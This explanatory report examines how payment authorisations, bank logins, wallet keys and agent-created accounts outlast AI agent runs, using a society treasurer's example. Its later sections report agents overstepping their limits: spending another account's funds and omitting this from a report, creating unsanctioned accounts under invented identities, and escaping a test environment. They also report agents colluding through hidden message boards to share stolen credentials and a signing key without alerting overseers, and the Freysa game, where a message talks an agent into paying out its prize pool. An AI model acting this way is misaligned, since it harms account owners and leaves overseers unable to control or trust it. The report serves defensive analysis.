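A broker keeps the outside service's credential away from the agent. The agent sends its request to a gateway, which checks the agent's identity, adds the API key and forwards the request. The white paper suggests this for older services that support nothing more secure than a key. A broker works well for long and interrupted work, because the agent can stop, restart or move to another machine while the key stays at the gateway.

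The permanent key still exists, however, and the broker's operator has to protect it and eventually delete it. The broker must also check whether an agent that returns in October is still entitled to the access it had in July, because a valid identity alone doesn't establish that. If the broker lets the agent send a request that creates a new API key, the service's reply will contain that key. Unless the operator blocks such requests or removes the key from the reply, the agent will have a permanent credential of its own.

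## Cards and payment authorisations given to agents

A permission to spend money can have an expiry date, as a token can. It can also set a maximum amount and name a merchant, limits that most keys lack. Card companies and AI companies have built several systems around these limits. The systems control single purchases well but have less effect on commitments that continue after a purchase, such as subscriptions.

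### One purchase, from instruction to settlement

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) specifies unusually clearly which record authorises an agent at each step. It uses payment mandates, signed records of what an agent may buy within stated limits. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, an "open" mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to choose, and a "closed" mandate covers one basket at one price.

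Suppose the society's treasurer asks the agent to buy a month of web hosting for at most $50, and then goes to lunch.

1. The agent drafts the limits, and a separate screen shows them to the treasurer, who approves them. This screen must not run on a language model. The resulting open mandate is the agent's authority to shop, and it lapses at its expiry time if it has one.
2. The agent chooses a $12 plan, and the host returns a signed copy of the basket and price. This copy authorises no payment.
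3. The agent signs closed mandates for that basket. The payment mandate names the host, the amount and the card, and is useless for any other basket.
4. The company that holds the treasurer's card details checks the payment mandate against the limits and releases a payment credential. That company decides how long the credential lasts.
5. The host checks its own mandate for the basket, and its payment processor charges the card. The money usually arrives a day or more later, which is called settlement. By then the open mandate may have expired, but this does not undo a charge that the bank has already approved.
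6. The host and the processor issue signed receipts. These authorise nothing further and have no expiry date.

If the treasurer stays at the screen, they approve the exact basket and price themselves, so the agent never needs an open mandate.

The expiry field is optional, but AP2 recommends the shortest time that lets the agent finish. In the worked example in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the mandate lasts one hour and allows up to $200 at one merchant. The agent signs a $199 purchase 13 seconds after the mandate begins, 59 minutes and 47 seconds before it expires.

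AP2 forbids the agent to present an open mandate again unless the first attempt was rejected. This rule relies on the agent to comply, but the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, so a cautious company holding the card would keep its own list of the mandates it had honoured. The payment specification also describes no way to withdraw a mandate early, which makes a short expiry more important.

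### Single-use tokens

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) takes a narrower approach. The buyer saves a card with the company that runs the agent. For each purchase, that company sends the card details and a set of limits to a payment firm, receives a token in return, and passes the token to the merchant. ACP's *Delegate payment* page requires the limits to state a maximum amount, a merchant, a checkout session and an expiry time. Each token can be used only once, so a token for the first month's hosting could not pay for the second.

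Stripe's version is the shared payment token. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the seller can charge the card without seeing its number, and the agent sets the maximum charge to the purchase total. The agent can revoke the token at any time. "Agent" here includes the business that runs the software, because the customer's payment method is stored in that business's Stripe account. A customer who changes their mind would presumably have to ask that business to revoke the token, or ask their bank to block the card.

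The token may last only minutes, but the agent's operator keeps the card on file and can create another token from it for the next purchase. A customer who wants to end the arrangement therefore has to remove the saved card as well.

### Agent tokens from Visa and Mastercard

Visa uses two records with different lifetimes. The first, an agent token, is meant to outlast the purchase. It substitutes for the card number, and Visa issues it for use through a particular agent. The customer enters the card once, proves their identity to the bank if it asks, and sets up a passkey, a sign-in key held on their own device. The agent's operator then keeps the token's identifier, which Visa requires for every later purchase with that card.

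The second record is an instruction for a particular purchase. Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) requires a description, an amount above which a payment should fail, and an end time. The merchant's name and a schedule for repeated payments are optional. The guide's sample request shows how broad a valid instruction can be. Its placeholder values leave the merchant blank, set the limit at $10,000 and allow weekly payments.

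The agent needs a purchase instruction to retrieve the payment credentials, so a leftover agent token is less dangerous than a leftover card number. But a request to cancel an instruction must include the ID that Visa returned when the agent created it, and Visa tells developers to save the ID for this purpose. An agent that loses the ID at the end of its run cannot cancel the instruction in the ordinary way.

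Mastercard says its Agent Pay programme uses agentic tokens with controls on individual transactions, along with data on the customer's intent, including spending limits and how long they are valid. Mastercard and Google have also published Verifiable Intent, an open framework for proving what a customer asked for. It joins the customer's verified identity, their instructions and the resulting transaction in one tamper-resistant record, according to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards. As in AP2, the customer can either confirm the final purchase or set limits and leave the choice to the agent. One example from the project is an instruction to buy a racket and some balls for under $300 from a named shop.

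### Which systems are in use

Companies have published documentation for more agent payment systems than they have widely deployed. The Agentic Commerce Protocol site lists OpenAI's Instant Checkout in ChatGPT as the protocol's first user. Among payment firms, Stripe labelled its shared tokens a private preview in June 2026. Adyen's *Agentic Payments integration with ACP checkout flow* describes the company's own tokens, and Checkout.com labels its version, described in *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, a beta.

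AP2 mandates are an optional part of the Universal Commerce Protocol, a wider standard for online shopping, and take effect only where both the merchant and the shopping platform declare support. Visa began with a pilot in September 2025 and still approves each company before it can handle live payments. Mastercard planned to enable every US cardholder for Agent Pay by the 2025 holiday season, though this would not show how many used it. PYMNTS reported in *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* that Mastercard had not yet built Verifiable Intent into Agent Pay when it announced the standard in March 2026.

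The table compares the limits. Mastercard's row is less exact than the others because it is based on the company's general descriptions rather than a technical specification. In every case, the customer can also ask the issuer to block the card.

| Record | Payer identified by | Merchant limit | Amount cap | Expiry | Who can revoke it | Evidence for a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACP token (Stripe's version) | Saved payment method | One seller | Required | Required | Agent's operator | Token events and ordinary payment records |
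| AP2 open mandate | User's approval and chosen card | Optional list | Optional | Optional | No early step described | Signed mandate |
| AP2 closed mandate | Card, with the user's or agent's signature | One payee | Exact price | Optional | No early step described | Signed mandates and receipts |
| Visa purchase instruction | Customer record, card token and passkey | Optional | Required | Required | Agent's operator, with proof of identity | Instruction and payment confirmation |
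| Mastercard agentic token | Card behind the token | Customer's instructions | Transaction limit | Validity period | Card issuer | Intent data linked to the purchase |

Signed records can settle whether a customer approved a given limit, but they help much less when the agent stays within the limit and buys the wrong thing. If the customer in the racket example receives a child's racket for $280, the record shows a valid purchase, and it may help the shop more than the customer. The customer can still make an ordinary complaint about the goods, and under the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec* the merchant handles refunds and chargebacks (card payments that a bank reverses after a dispute).

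Evidence of what the customer authorised also has to outlast the authorisation, because the customer may not notice a charge until the next statement, weeks after the agent has stopped. AP2 lets the merchant and the payment companies supply copies of the mandates and receipts, so a dispute does not depend on the agent's own files, but it does not specify how long anyone must keep them.

### What the conference card permits

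The society's virtual card has a monthly limit of $50, so it permits $600 in charges a year and $1,800 over its three-year life, for a task that needed $12. A total limit of $50 and a seven-day expiry would cap the charges at $50.

The cap and the expiry date do different jobs, as the four combinations show.

| Limit | No end date | Seven-day expiry |
|---|---|---|
| $50 a month | $600 a year | $50, or $100 if a new month begins during the week |
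| $50 in total | $50, at any time | $50, within the week |

If a card's $50 monthly limit resets on the first, an agent could spend $50 on the 31st and another $50 the next day, for a total of $100. A cap on total spending with no expiry date prevents this, but someone could still find the card number two years later and spend whatever was left.

The seven-day card would have done roughly what the society wanted. The first $12 would have paid for a month of hosting, and the conference would have ended within that month. The other $38 would have expired after a week, so the host's second charge would have failed.

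If the conference were ten weeks away, the site would go offline before it began if the society used the same card. The society would need to authorise three monthly payments. It could do this with an AP2 mandate that names the host, allows three monthly payments and sets a total budget of $36, but not with ACP's one-time tokens.

Someone has to keep a running total for a budget of this kind, because the signed mandate does not change as the agent spends. Developers also have to check the units, because AP2 defines the maximum for a single payment in cents, but one example on the same page gives it as 100.50, which looks like dollars. Confusing the two would make the cap a hundred times too high or too low.

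### What a purchase leaves behind

An agent's permission to pay can expire on time and still leave the merchant with a means of charging the customer, such as a stored card. When a customer agrees to store a card during a purchase, Visa allows the merchant to make later charges under that standing instruction. Its examples include cleaning fees for a hired car and goods that were out of stock when ordered. An agent that ticks "save this card" at the checkout may therefore have agreed to more than one charge. A merchant that stores a single-use token can't charge it again, but the society's virtual card number would keep working.

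A prepaid balance can also outlast the card. Suppose the agent had bought $40 of credit from a text-message service to send booking confirmations and used $5. Cancelling the card would leave the other $35 at the service, where anyone with the API key could spend it. No card limit would apply, because the society had already paid. Any refund would depend on the service's terms.

Services that bill after use can leave a debt that a card limit doesn't prevent. If the maps service bills $70 at the end of the month, a card with a $50 limit will decline the charge, but the society still owes the $70. To limit what it owes, somebody has to set a usage limit at the maps service itself.

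### Cancelling the card and cancelling the contract

A subscription combines a stored means of payment with an agreement to keep paying. The treasurer can cancel the card, but this does not end the agreement, which is part of the terms the agent accepted from the host. The bank is not a party to those terms.

If the treasurer cancels the card the day after the conference without contacting the host, the next $12 charge will fail. The host may then suspend the site and close the account. Or its terms may let the subscription run until the customer cancels, in which case it could claim $36 after three months. Its reminders would go to the agent's forgotten mailbox. Whether the society would have to pay depends on those terms and on whether the agent's acceptance of them bound the society.

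Replacing a card may not stop the charges. Mastercard's Automatic Billing Updater reduces failed payments after a card's number or expiry date changes. This helps customers who want to keep their subscriptions after losing a card, but a treasurer who reported a card lost to end a forgotten subscription could find the host charging the new one. Mastercard also offers banks a tool that lets cardholders manage subscriptions, which is closer to what the treasurer needs.

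The contract also continues on its own terms under the newer systems if a Stripe token or an AP2 mandate expires, although the merchant cannot collect another payment under that token or mandate. The treasurer should cancel with the host first, save the confirmation, and close the card once any final charge or refund has gone through.

### Agents inside bank accounts

Many people skip these systems and give an agent their bank login. In October 2026 the news site Axios reported that large US banks had found agents they had not approved inside customers' accounts. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) describes other customers connecting an agent such as Meta's Muse through Plaid, a service that shares financial data. Plaid may hold the customer's login or reach the account through the bank's own portal.

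Much of the coverage called AI agents that accessed customers' bank accounts "unauthorised", without distinguishing between two situations. In most cases, the customer had authorised the agent but the bank had not. Madison Mills, a reporter at Axios, explained in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that many customers had broken their bank's terms of service by giving their passwords to agents it had not vetted. In other cases, agents appeared to have done things the customer had not approved either. Mills described an agent that called a bank to complain without consulting the account holder. She also said that the agents were not hacking or draining accounts.

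The second kind of case matters more for AI safety, but the evidence for it is weaker. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* notes that this evidence comes from unnamed sources at several banks. According to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*, a separate Reuters report that major banks were blocking agents relied on two unnamed people.

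Statements on the record are milder. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. Richard Wurster, chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, said it blocked "tens and twenties" of attempts from major agents each week. In Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps*, he says he gets a daily report and the number is "not many". His figure covers only agents that Schwab recognised. A senior bank official, also unnamed, told Axios that banks struggle to tell agents apart, or to distinguish an agent authorised by a customer from one that has gone rogue, so the true number could be higher.

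The banks have mostly responded by restricting access:

- JPMorgan Chase is blocking outside agents that try to log in with customers' passwords. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called them "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan".
- Citigroup does not let outside agents log in or make transactions directly, but allows limited read-only access through approved data-sharing companies.
- Bank of America is restricting access, and its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a person involved when money leaves an account.
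- Schwab is building a connection through which agents could read balances but not move money.

Some banks are preparing to shut customer accounts quickly after unwanted access and then restore them, according to TechRadar's *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, objected to treating customer-authorised agents as attackers. He thought banks should support these agents, with read-only access as an option, and said full access with a customer's login needed more care.

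Read-only access is a sensible compromise because a bank login has none of the limits in the table of payment systems. It is not restricted to particular merchants, has no cap lower than the bank's own, and usually does not expire. If the treasurer had given the agent the society's bank login instead of a $50 card, the agent could have reached the society's whole balance. Blocking an agent at the bank also leaves the password in the agent's files, so the customer still has to change it.

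It is less clear who pays if such an agent sends money by mistake. Engadget interprets the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the main US law on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, as leaving the loss with the customer, because the customer handed over the login voluntarily. Engadget cites no provision, court ruling or regulator for this. IBTimes UK says responsibility would depend on the circumstances, the law and the contracts involved, and TechRadar calls the question unsettled.

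Engadget's reading is easier to accept when the customer asked the agent to make payments and it made a bad one than when the customer asked only for a review of their spending and the agent transferred money anyway. The customer chose to share the password in both cases, but chose to allow payments only in the first. Until a court or regulator has addressed the second kind of loss, a customer who relies on the bank to refund it takes a considerable risk.

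## Wallets whose keys an agent holds

A bank can block a card that an agent has left behind, but often nobody can block a wallet. The society's wallet contains the private key to an address with $20 in digital dollars, recorded on a shared ledger.

To pay somebody, the wallet software writes a transaction with a recipient and an amount, and uses the private key to compute a signature for it. It sends both to the computers that maintain the ledger, which record the transfer if the signature matches the address and the balance is large enough. They don't check who ran the software, so anyone else with a copy of the key can spend the $20 as easily as the agent can.

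The ledger has no ordinary procedure for reversing a payment, whereas a cardholder can dispute one. The owner also cannot change the key to an ordinary address like a password, because the address is permanently tied to that key. If somebody else may have a copy of the key, the owner has to move the money to an address with a new key before the other person spends it. Any money that arrives at the old address later is also at risk. The owner of a programmable account can instead change its rules so that it stops accepting the old key.

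Digital dollars have an issuer. Circle, which issues the widely used USDC, can block an address from sending or receiving it. This freezes the money but doesn't cancel the key, and Circle is unlikely to step in for someone who has lost track of $20.

### An agent with the raw key

In the simplest arrangement, the agent's software creates the key and saves it on the machine where the agent runs. The agent writes a payment, signs it and sends it to the network without asking anyone. The operator can prevent the payment only by stopping the agent before it sends the transaction.

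Wallet software can check a transaction before signing it. MetaMask's agent wallet, for example, scans transactions, rejects those it identifies as malicious, and holds suspicious ones until the user approves them. Scanning helps guard against an agent's mistakes, but it offers less protection when a key is left in a file, because anyone who copies the file can sign with other software that doesn't scan.

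Retrieving the money can also be awkward. Many of these wallets run on Ethereum, which charges a fee for each transaction in its own currency, ether. If the society's address holds $20 in USDC and no ether, the treasurer may have to send it a little ether before moving the USDC.

### A company that signs under a spending policy

The agent can instead ask a company to sign transactions for it. *Agentic Wallet CLI*, from the US cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, describes a wallet whose private key stays in Coinbase's infrastructure. A payment from this wallet takes four steps.

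1. The agent signs in with a six-digit code that Coinbase sends to an email address.
2. The agent requests a payment to a particular address.
3. Coinbase checks the amount against a cap for the session and another for each transaction, and screens the transfer against US sanctions lists.
4. If the request passes, Coinbase's system signs the transaction and submits it to the ledger.

The user's caps or Coinbase's screening can stop the payment in the third step. After the fourth step, the payment is as final as one made with a raw key.

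Coinbase's *Policy Engine* lets developers write more detailed rules. It applies the first rule that matches a request and rejects any request that matches none. One sample rule accepts only transactions of up to one ether to a listed address. That rule doesn't limit the total, so an agent could send one ether to the same address a hundred times.

The rules also can't reliably limit an agent that has permission to change them. Coinbase lets an API key modify policies only if the key has a specific permission, which an operator should leave off the agent's key. Exporting the private key also weakens the rules, because anyone with a copy can sign outside Coinbase, where its policies don't apply. Coinbase's *Server Wallets* offers key export for backup and for moving to another provider.

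Coinbase says that users control the agentic wallet through their email and that it has no custody of their funds. It also says that it cannot access the keys of its server wallets, which it keeps in secure enclaves (isolated areas of a computer). Circle divides control between two key shares, never exposes either to the agent, and says it cannot move funds without the user's authorisation. Whether or not these companies are legally custodians, the agent has no copy of the key, so the owner can clean up by ending the agent's access, without moving the money.

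The agent's sign-in then becomes the concern. Coinbase's *Quickstart* lists a command that keeps the session active between runs. Even without a saved session, a later run may still get in, because Coinbase's *authenticate-wallet*, a set of instructions for agents, tells an agent with access to the email to sign in by itself. An agent that set up its own mailbox can therefore return to the wallet as long as it can read the mail.

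Other providers give the agent an API key. One example is Sponge, a wallet service included in the documentation for Base, a blockchain network that Coinbase started. An agent registers with a single request and stores the key it receives. While the key works, it needs the same protection as a private key, but companies can normally cancel API keys they issue.

Products with similar names also give agents different amounts of freedom. With Coinbase's command-line wallet, an agent can send money to any address, within the caps. According to Coinbase, an agent using the version that connects through MCP can pay only for certain online services, and only the user can transfer funds elsewhere or change the limits. Another Coinbase wallet has a mode that returns an approval link for each transaction, so a person can refuse any payment.

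### A programmable account with a limited key

On Ethereum and compatible networks, an account can itself be a program on the ledger. The program applies the owner's rules to each request, so different keys can have different powers. The Ethereum standard ERC-4337 defines how such accounts receive and check signed requests. A later standard, EIP-7702, lets an ordinary address adopt such a program, but the address's original private key keeps full control. If an agent saved that key, a spending limit on another key does not restrict the agent.

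A session key is a temporary key that an account accepts for limited purposes. Base's *Create Onchain Subscription Payments with Spend Permissions* describes spend permissions as similar to session keys but more secure, because the owner approves a specific token, allowance, period, start and end. Coinbase's *Spend Permissions* explains how they work.

1. The owner signs a permission that names the agent's address as the spender, and the ledger records the approval.
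2. The agent uses its own key to sign a request for part of the allowance.
3. A shared program on the ledger checks that the request comes from the named spender, that the permission is in force, and that enough allowance remains for the current period.
4. The program moves the money from the owner's account to the agent's address.

The owner can stop further withdrawals by permanently revoking the permission. According to Coinbase, only the owner's account can revoke it, so an owner who has lost access to that account needs the permission to have an end date. The agent's key still exists after that date, but the agent can't use it to withdraw more from the owner.

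The end date is optional, and Base sets none by default. The sample permission for AI agents in Base's guide has an allowance that refills every 30 days and no end date. One of Coinbase's samples also has no end date and allows 10 USDC every seven days, or $520 over 52 weeks if the account holds that much. A developer who copies either sample recreates the problem with the society's monthly card limit.

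A spend permission also has no field for the final recipient. It limits how much the agent can take, but not what the agent does with the money afterwards. A Coinbase policy can restrict the destination, so an owner concerned about that may prefer the policy or use both.

The cap protects the owner only if the agent doesn't also control the owner's account. In Coinbase's sample code, one program creates both the smart account and the account that owns it. If an agent ran that code and kept the operator's credentials, it could grant itself a larger allowance.

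### The society's $20 after the run

Suppose the agent finishes after two hours without spending any of the $20. In the first row of the table, the agent saved the raw key in the project folder. In the second, it uses a wallet like Coinbase's, with a cap of $5 per transaction, a figure invented for this example. In the third, the society keeps the $20 in its own programmable account and lets the agent withdraw up to $20 during a single 21-day period, with the permission ending on the last day.

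| Arrangement | What still works if nobody acts | Most that somebody could spend | How the society ends the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw key | Every copy of the key | $20, at any time | Moves the money to an address with a new key |
| Company signs under a policy | A saved session, or a new sign-in by email | $20, in four payments of $5, unless a session cap is lower | Ends the session and the agent's access to the mailbox |
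| Limited permission | The agent's key, until day 21 | $20 before the end date, nothing after | Waits, or revokes early |

With the raw key, the treasurer has to find the file before a stranger does and before a tidy volunteer deletes it.

In the second arrangement, access depends on whose mailbox the agent used. If it was the treasurer's, the treasurer can request a code and sign in, and the agent can't get another code by itself. If it was the free mailbox the agent opened, the treasurer needs the password file. Once the mail provider closes that mailbox after nine idle months, the society may be unable to sign in at all, although the $20 is still there. Coinbase advises customers to use an email address they control and, if they lose access to it, to recover it through the email provider.

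Only the limited permission needs no cleanup, and even that depends on its terms. If the $20 allowance refilled every seven days, the agent could withdraw $60 in three weeks from an account with enough money. If the agent withdrew $5 on the first day and never used it, the $5 would still be at the agent's address after the permission ended. Revoking the permission wouldn't return it, so the treasurer would have to treat it as money held under a raw key.

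### Buying a service without an account

A wallet can also reduce the number of accounts an agent needs. x402, a payment method for programs, lets an agent buy data from an online service without the usual account, stored card and API key. Its name comes from 402, the code that the web protocol HTTP has long reserved for "Payment Required".

The agent first sends an ordinary request for the data. The seller's server replies with code 402, a price and payment instructions. The agent's wallet signs a payment for that amount, and the agent sends the request again with the payment attached. The server, or a payment service working for it, checks the payment, and the server then sends the data. With Coinbase's command-line tool, the agent can do all of this in one command.

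The payment arrives with the request, so the seller has no later bill to send and doesn't need an account for the buyer or even to know who the buyer is. The agent also leaves no stored card or subscription with the seller, so the society has fewer leftovers to clean up.

*Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026), Coinbase's launch announcement, reports that x402 had been used for more than 50 million transactions. The figure is Coinbase's own, and a count of payments is a poor measure of how much money agents spent or how many were involved.

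Reppel and Nickerson expect agents to use x402 to buy API keys, computing power and storage, all of which can outlast a run. An agent can also turn its balance into something the wallet's limits no longer cover, such as gift cards. Coinbase lists a plugin for buying cards from Amazon, Netflix and other brands with USDC, without an account at the gift-card shop. The agent receives the codes in the chat, and whoever finds an unused code there can probably spend it, even if the society has since emptied the wallet.

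Having no account can also be a disadvantage, because the seller may know the buyer only as a wallet address. A treasurer who wants a refund, or wants to find out what the agent bought, then has no customer record to ask for. x402 suits a single lookup, such as finding the venue's coordinates. The society would be better off with an account in its own name for the booking site, since somebody may need to correct the site during the three weeks before the conference.

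### An agent with a prize fund

In November 2024, the developers of a game called Freysa gave an agent control of a pool of cryptocurrency and told it never to pay the money out. Players paid a fee for each message to the agent, and most of each fee went into the pool. After 481 failed attempts, one player's message led the agent to transfer the whole pool, worth about $47,000, to that player.

The payout was the game's prize, so it wasn't a theft, and the agent kept none of it. But the game shows that an instruction to the agent is weak protection for a treasury. A cap in the account's own rules would have applied whatever the agent decided.

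### The Sepolia case

Unlike the Freysa agent, which spent money that its developers had placed under its control, an OpenAI model spent money in June 2026 that nobody had given it. OpenAI published an incident report, which several news outlets have described and quoted.

The model, an internal research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family, was in training. Its task was to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency and deploy contracts (programs that run on the ledger) on Sepolia, a network for testing Ethereum software. Deployment requires a fee in test ether. OpenAI had "supplied no funded wallet and gave no permission to spend funds" from any account the model found, according to the report quoted in Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*.

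According to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, the model first tried to get test ether from faucets, services that give it away. When that failed, it turned to accounts whose recovery phrases were public. A recovery phrase is a list of words from which wallet software can recalculate private keys. The model checked 362 addresses, found one with enough test ether, and used its balance to pay for the deployment. The model didn't mention in its final report that it had spent another account's balance.

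This happened on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered it on 25 September, 91 days later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page and reports that the company discovered or disclosed most of them months afterwards. Sepolia's public ledger would have recorded the payment at once, but it identifies accounts only by address, and nothing about this address would have pointed to OpenAI.

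The model spent the tokens without authorisation and left the spending out of its report. The tokens had no market value, so the account's owner lost no money. The model looked for enough to pay a fee and spent it on the task, and none of the published descriptions mentions it collecting a surplus or moving funds to a wallet of its own. OpenAI, as quoted by Engadget, concluded that a model might act on its own judgment of the probable harm without getting the owner's permission.

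According to Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*, the model considered whether using the funds was ethical and based that judgment on two reasons: money behind a publicly known phrase was "effectively abandoned", and Sepolia's tokens were worthless anyway. The second reason would not apply to real money, but the first would, since people accidentally publish the keys to wallets with real balances. We can't tell from this case whether the model would have accepted the first reason alone.

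OpenAI says it has since added safeguards against live internet access in cases like this, and monitoring that alerts its security staff if a model gets it. These measures apply to OpenAI's own systems. The key to the Sepolia account remains public, and OpenAI cannot revoke it.

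## How later runs find and use what earlier runs left

Any agent that finds the Sepolia recovery phrase can spend from that account, even if it runs on another company's model. A later agent can likewise use anything else an earlier run left if the account, credential or funds still work, the credential is stored where the agent can read it, and the agent recognises what the credential is for.

### What reuse requires

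Suppose the society starts a new agent in the autumn to build a site for next year's conference. The new agent can sign in to the old hosting account using the file of passwords in the project folder, without remembering the first run. The first agent saved the password so that somebody could manage the booking site, and didn't need to foresee the second job.

The society might be glad that the new agent reuses the old account, since this avoids opening a second one. But it might object if it had asked the agent only to correct a spelling mistake in the programme, and the agent used the old password to publish the correction without asking.

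Each condition can fail separately. If the host had closed the account, the password would be useless. If the first agent had saved the file on a rented server that the society later gave up, the new agent could not read it. If the file held only an unlabeled string of forty characters, the new agent might not work out which service accepted it.

The more runs there are, the more likely it is that at least one will find a leftover key and recognise its use. If each run independently has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of *n* runs does is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is 1% for a single run, 63% for 100 runs and more than 99.9% for 1,000. The society, which uses an agent twice a year, could leave a key in an obscure place for years without any agent finding it. A company that runs thousands of agents in one shared environment should expect at least one to find it. If that agent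 then posts the key where others look, the chance for each later run rises well above 1%.

### Accounts reused in AISI's tests

AISI saw this happen in the cyber tests it ran from 25 to 28 July 2026. Each agent had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), seven models made 122 runs, and in 10 of these the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs.

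AISI's technical report, quoted in a blog post by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), describes an agent that opened a GitHub account and then a second one in the name of an invented person. The agent used both accounts to press for changes to a real software project, but the project's maintainer refused.

One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left public instructions for reusing its accounts and the material it had put online, and later agents found and used them. The accounts were still open, and because the instructions explained their purpose, the later agents had little to work out for themselves.

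Reuse has also occurred between different developers' models. In a post about outside tests of its models, OpenAI (2026) says that GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub token that another lab's agent had left publicly accessible to check whether a machine in the simulated network was contacting GitHub or another update service. OpenAI doesn't name the other model, but it was presumably Mythos 5, which took all the other unsanctioned actions. The two models had no shared training or memory that could explain the reuse. GitHub accepted the token because it was a bearer token, which works for anyone who has it.

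GPT-5.6 Sol then registered new accounts with companies that provide internet address records and with others that make a program on a private machine reachable from outside. It also set up a public connection to a server in its test environment. OpenAI says the connection and server were gone once the evaluation ended, but does not say whether anyone closed the new accounts.

The test conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had turned off the cyber classifiers that developers use to block misuse. The legal news service Out-Law points out that AISI also had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. AISI does not think the prompt error fully explains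 the behaviour, because in some runs agents acted the same way even when they had the instructions they needed. It reports no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

The reuse also makes AISI's count harder to interpret. A run that finds working accounts, with instructions, starts differently from one that finds nothing, so the 10 runs may not be 10 independent decisions to go beyond the task. Dividing 10 by 122 gives a poor estimate of how often an agent working alone would go beyond the task.

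AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it on 28 July. It later worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says GitHub suspended "the account", in the singular, so it is unclear what happened to the second one.

### Lasting access in the Hugging Face incident

In a larger incident, several resources stayed usable for days and passed between many agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August.

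The agents were supposed to work separately, but they all used OpenAI's internal copy of Artifactory, a service that stores software packages. They discovered that they could also leave messages and files there. OpenAI traces this kind of improvised channel to earlier training, in which agents wrote notes in shared places, often as a memory aid or to test a system. Other agents sometimes found the notes and inferred that there were other agents. In May 2026, one agent that lacked a file it needed left a message asking any other agent to upload it.

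#### The accounts of 26 June

On 26 June, an agent with administrator access to Artifactory created a user account that would remain after its run. OpenAI describes one such account, but its timeline lists two, created nine minutes apart. Agents kept using administrator access until 4 July and shared credentials through their message board.

OpenAI's security staff investigated suspicious network activity on 27 June and linked it to the evaluation, but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. They found the unauthorised access on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had made Artifactory unavailable. Agents that used it less heavily might have kept the account for longer, since the outage prompted the closer look.

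OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt copy on 6 July. The rebuild erased the old messages, but agents had set up a new board by 8 July. OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier board existed, and it found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. Earlier runs can thus influence later ones through the model itself, by strengthening a habit of looking in shared places, though an agent with that habit still has to find a password.

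#### Credentials posted for other agents

On 9 July, agents obtained access tokens for the rebuilt service that were valid for one year. Their runs lasted days at most, so agents that OpenAI had not yet started could have used the tokens. OpenAI does not say whether the agents chose the one-year term or the service set it by default, so the length is weak evidence of what they intended. Later attempts to obtain administrator rights failed, and OpenAI removed Artifactory from that research environment after 20 July.

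The next day, an agent came across 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. It confirmed that they worked and posted them to the message board, where any agent that read the board in later evaluations could use them. METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, says in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agent found only two working credentials.

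METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human to hacking, cheating or other unwanted activity, but none in which it did. In METR's paraphrase, one agent thought of reporting exposed credentials but decided that this was not its task.

Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, including the ones that had coordinated most of the attack. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July, and one of them then posted on the board that a credential no longer worked.

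#### The signing key

Also on 13 July, agents obtained the signing key that Artifactory used for administrator credentials. They left a copy in Artifactory storage that anyone on the service could read, along with the material needed to decrypt it and code for creating new credentials.

Six days later, agents running on a different internal model found these files, which agents in an earlier evaluation had left. They used the key to create a new administrator credential, which Artifactory accepted. OpenAI points out that agents that can create new credentials don't need to keep a hidden program running inside the system.

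Early on 20 July, OpenAI staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. OpenAI gives precise times for one administrator account, which an agent created on the afternoon of 19 July and staff deleted about eight hours later. Deleting all 22 accounts would not have been enough while the old signing key still worked.

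OpenAI had tested these models without the safeguards it uses in its products. When it later tested them with the standard ChatGPT instructions and software, their tendency to break into infrastructure fell by as much as a hundredfold. The findings therefore show how leftovers can pass between agents but are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use.

### The cases compared

The table uses "found" for anything that belonged to somebody else, including the signing key, which the agents took.

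| Resource | Created, granted or found | Where the credential lay | Who reused it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub accounts in AISI's tests | Created | Instructions for reuse in public GitHub messages | Later agents on the same challenge | Up to three days of testing, then until GitHub acted |
| GitHub token in AISI's tests | Found by GPT-5.6 Sol | Publicly accessible | GPT-5.6 Sol, after another developer's agent | Not stated |
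| Artifactory users of 26 June | Created | Agents shared credentials on the message board | Agents in the same evaluation used administrator access | 9 days until discovery |
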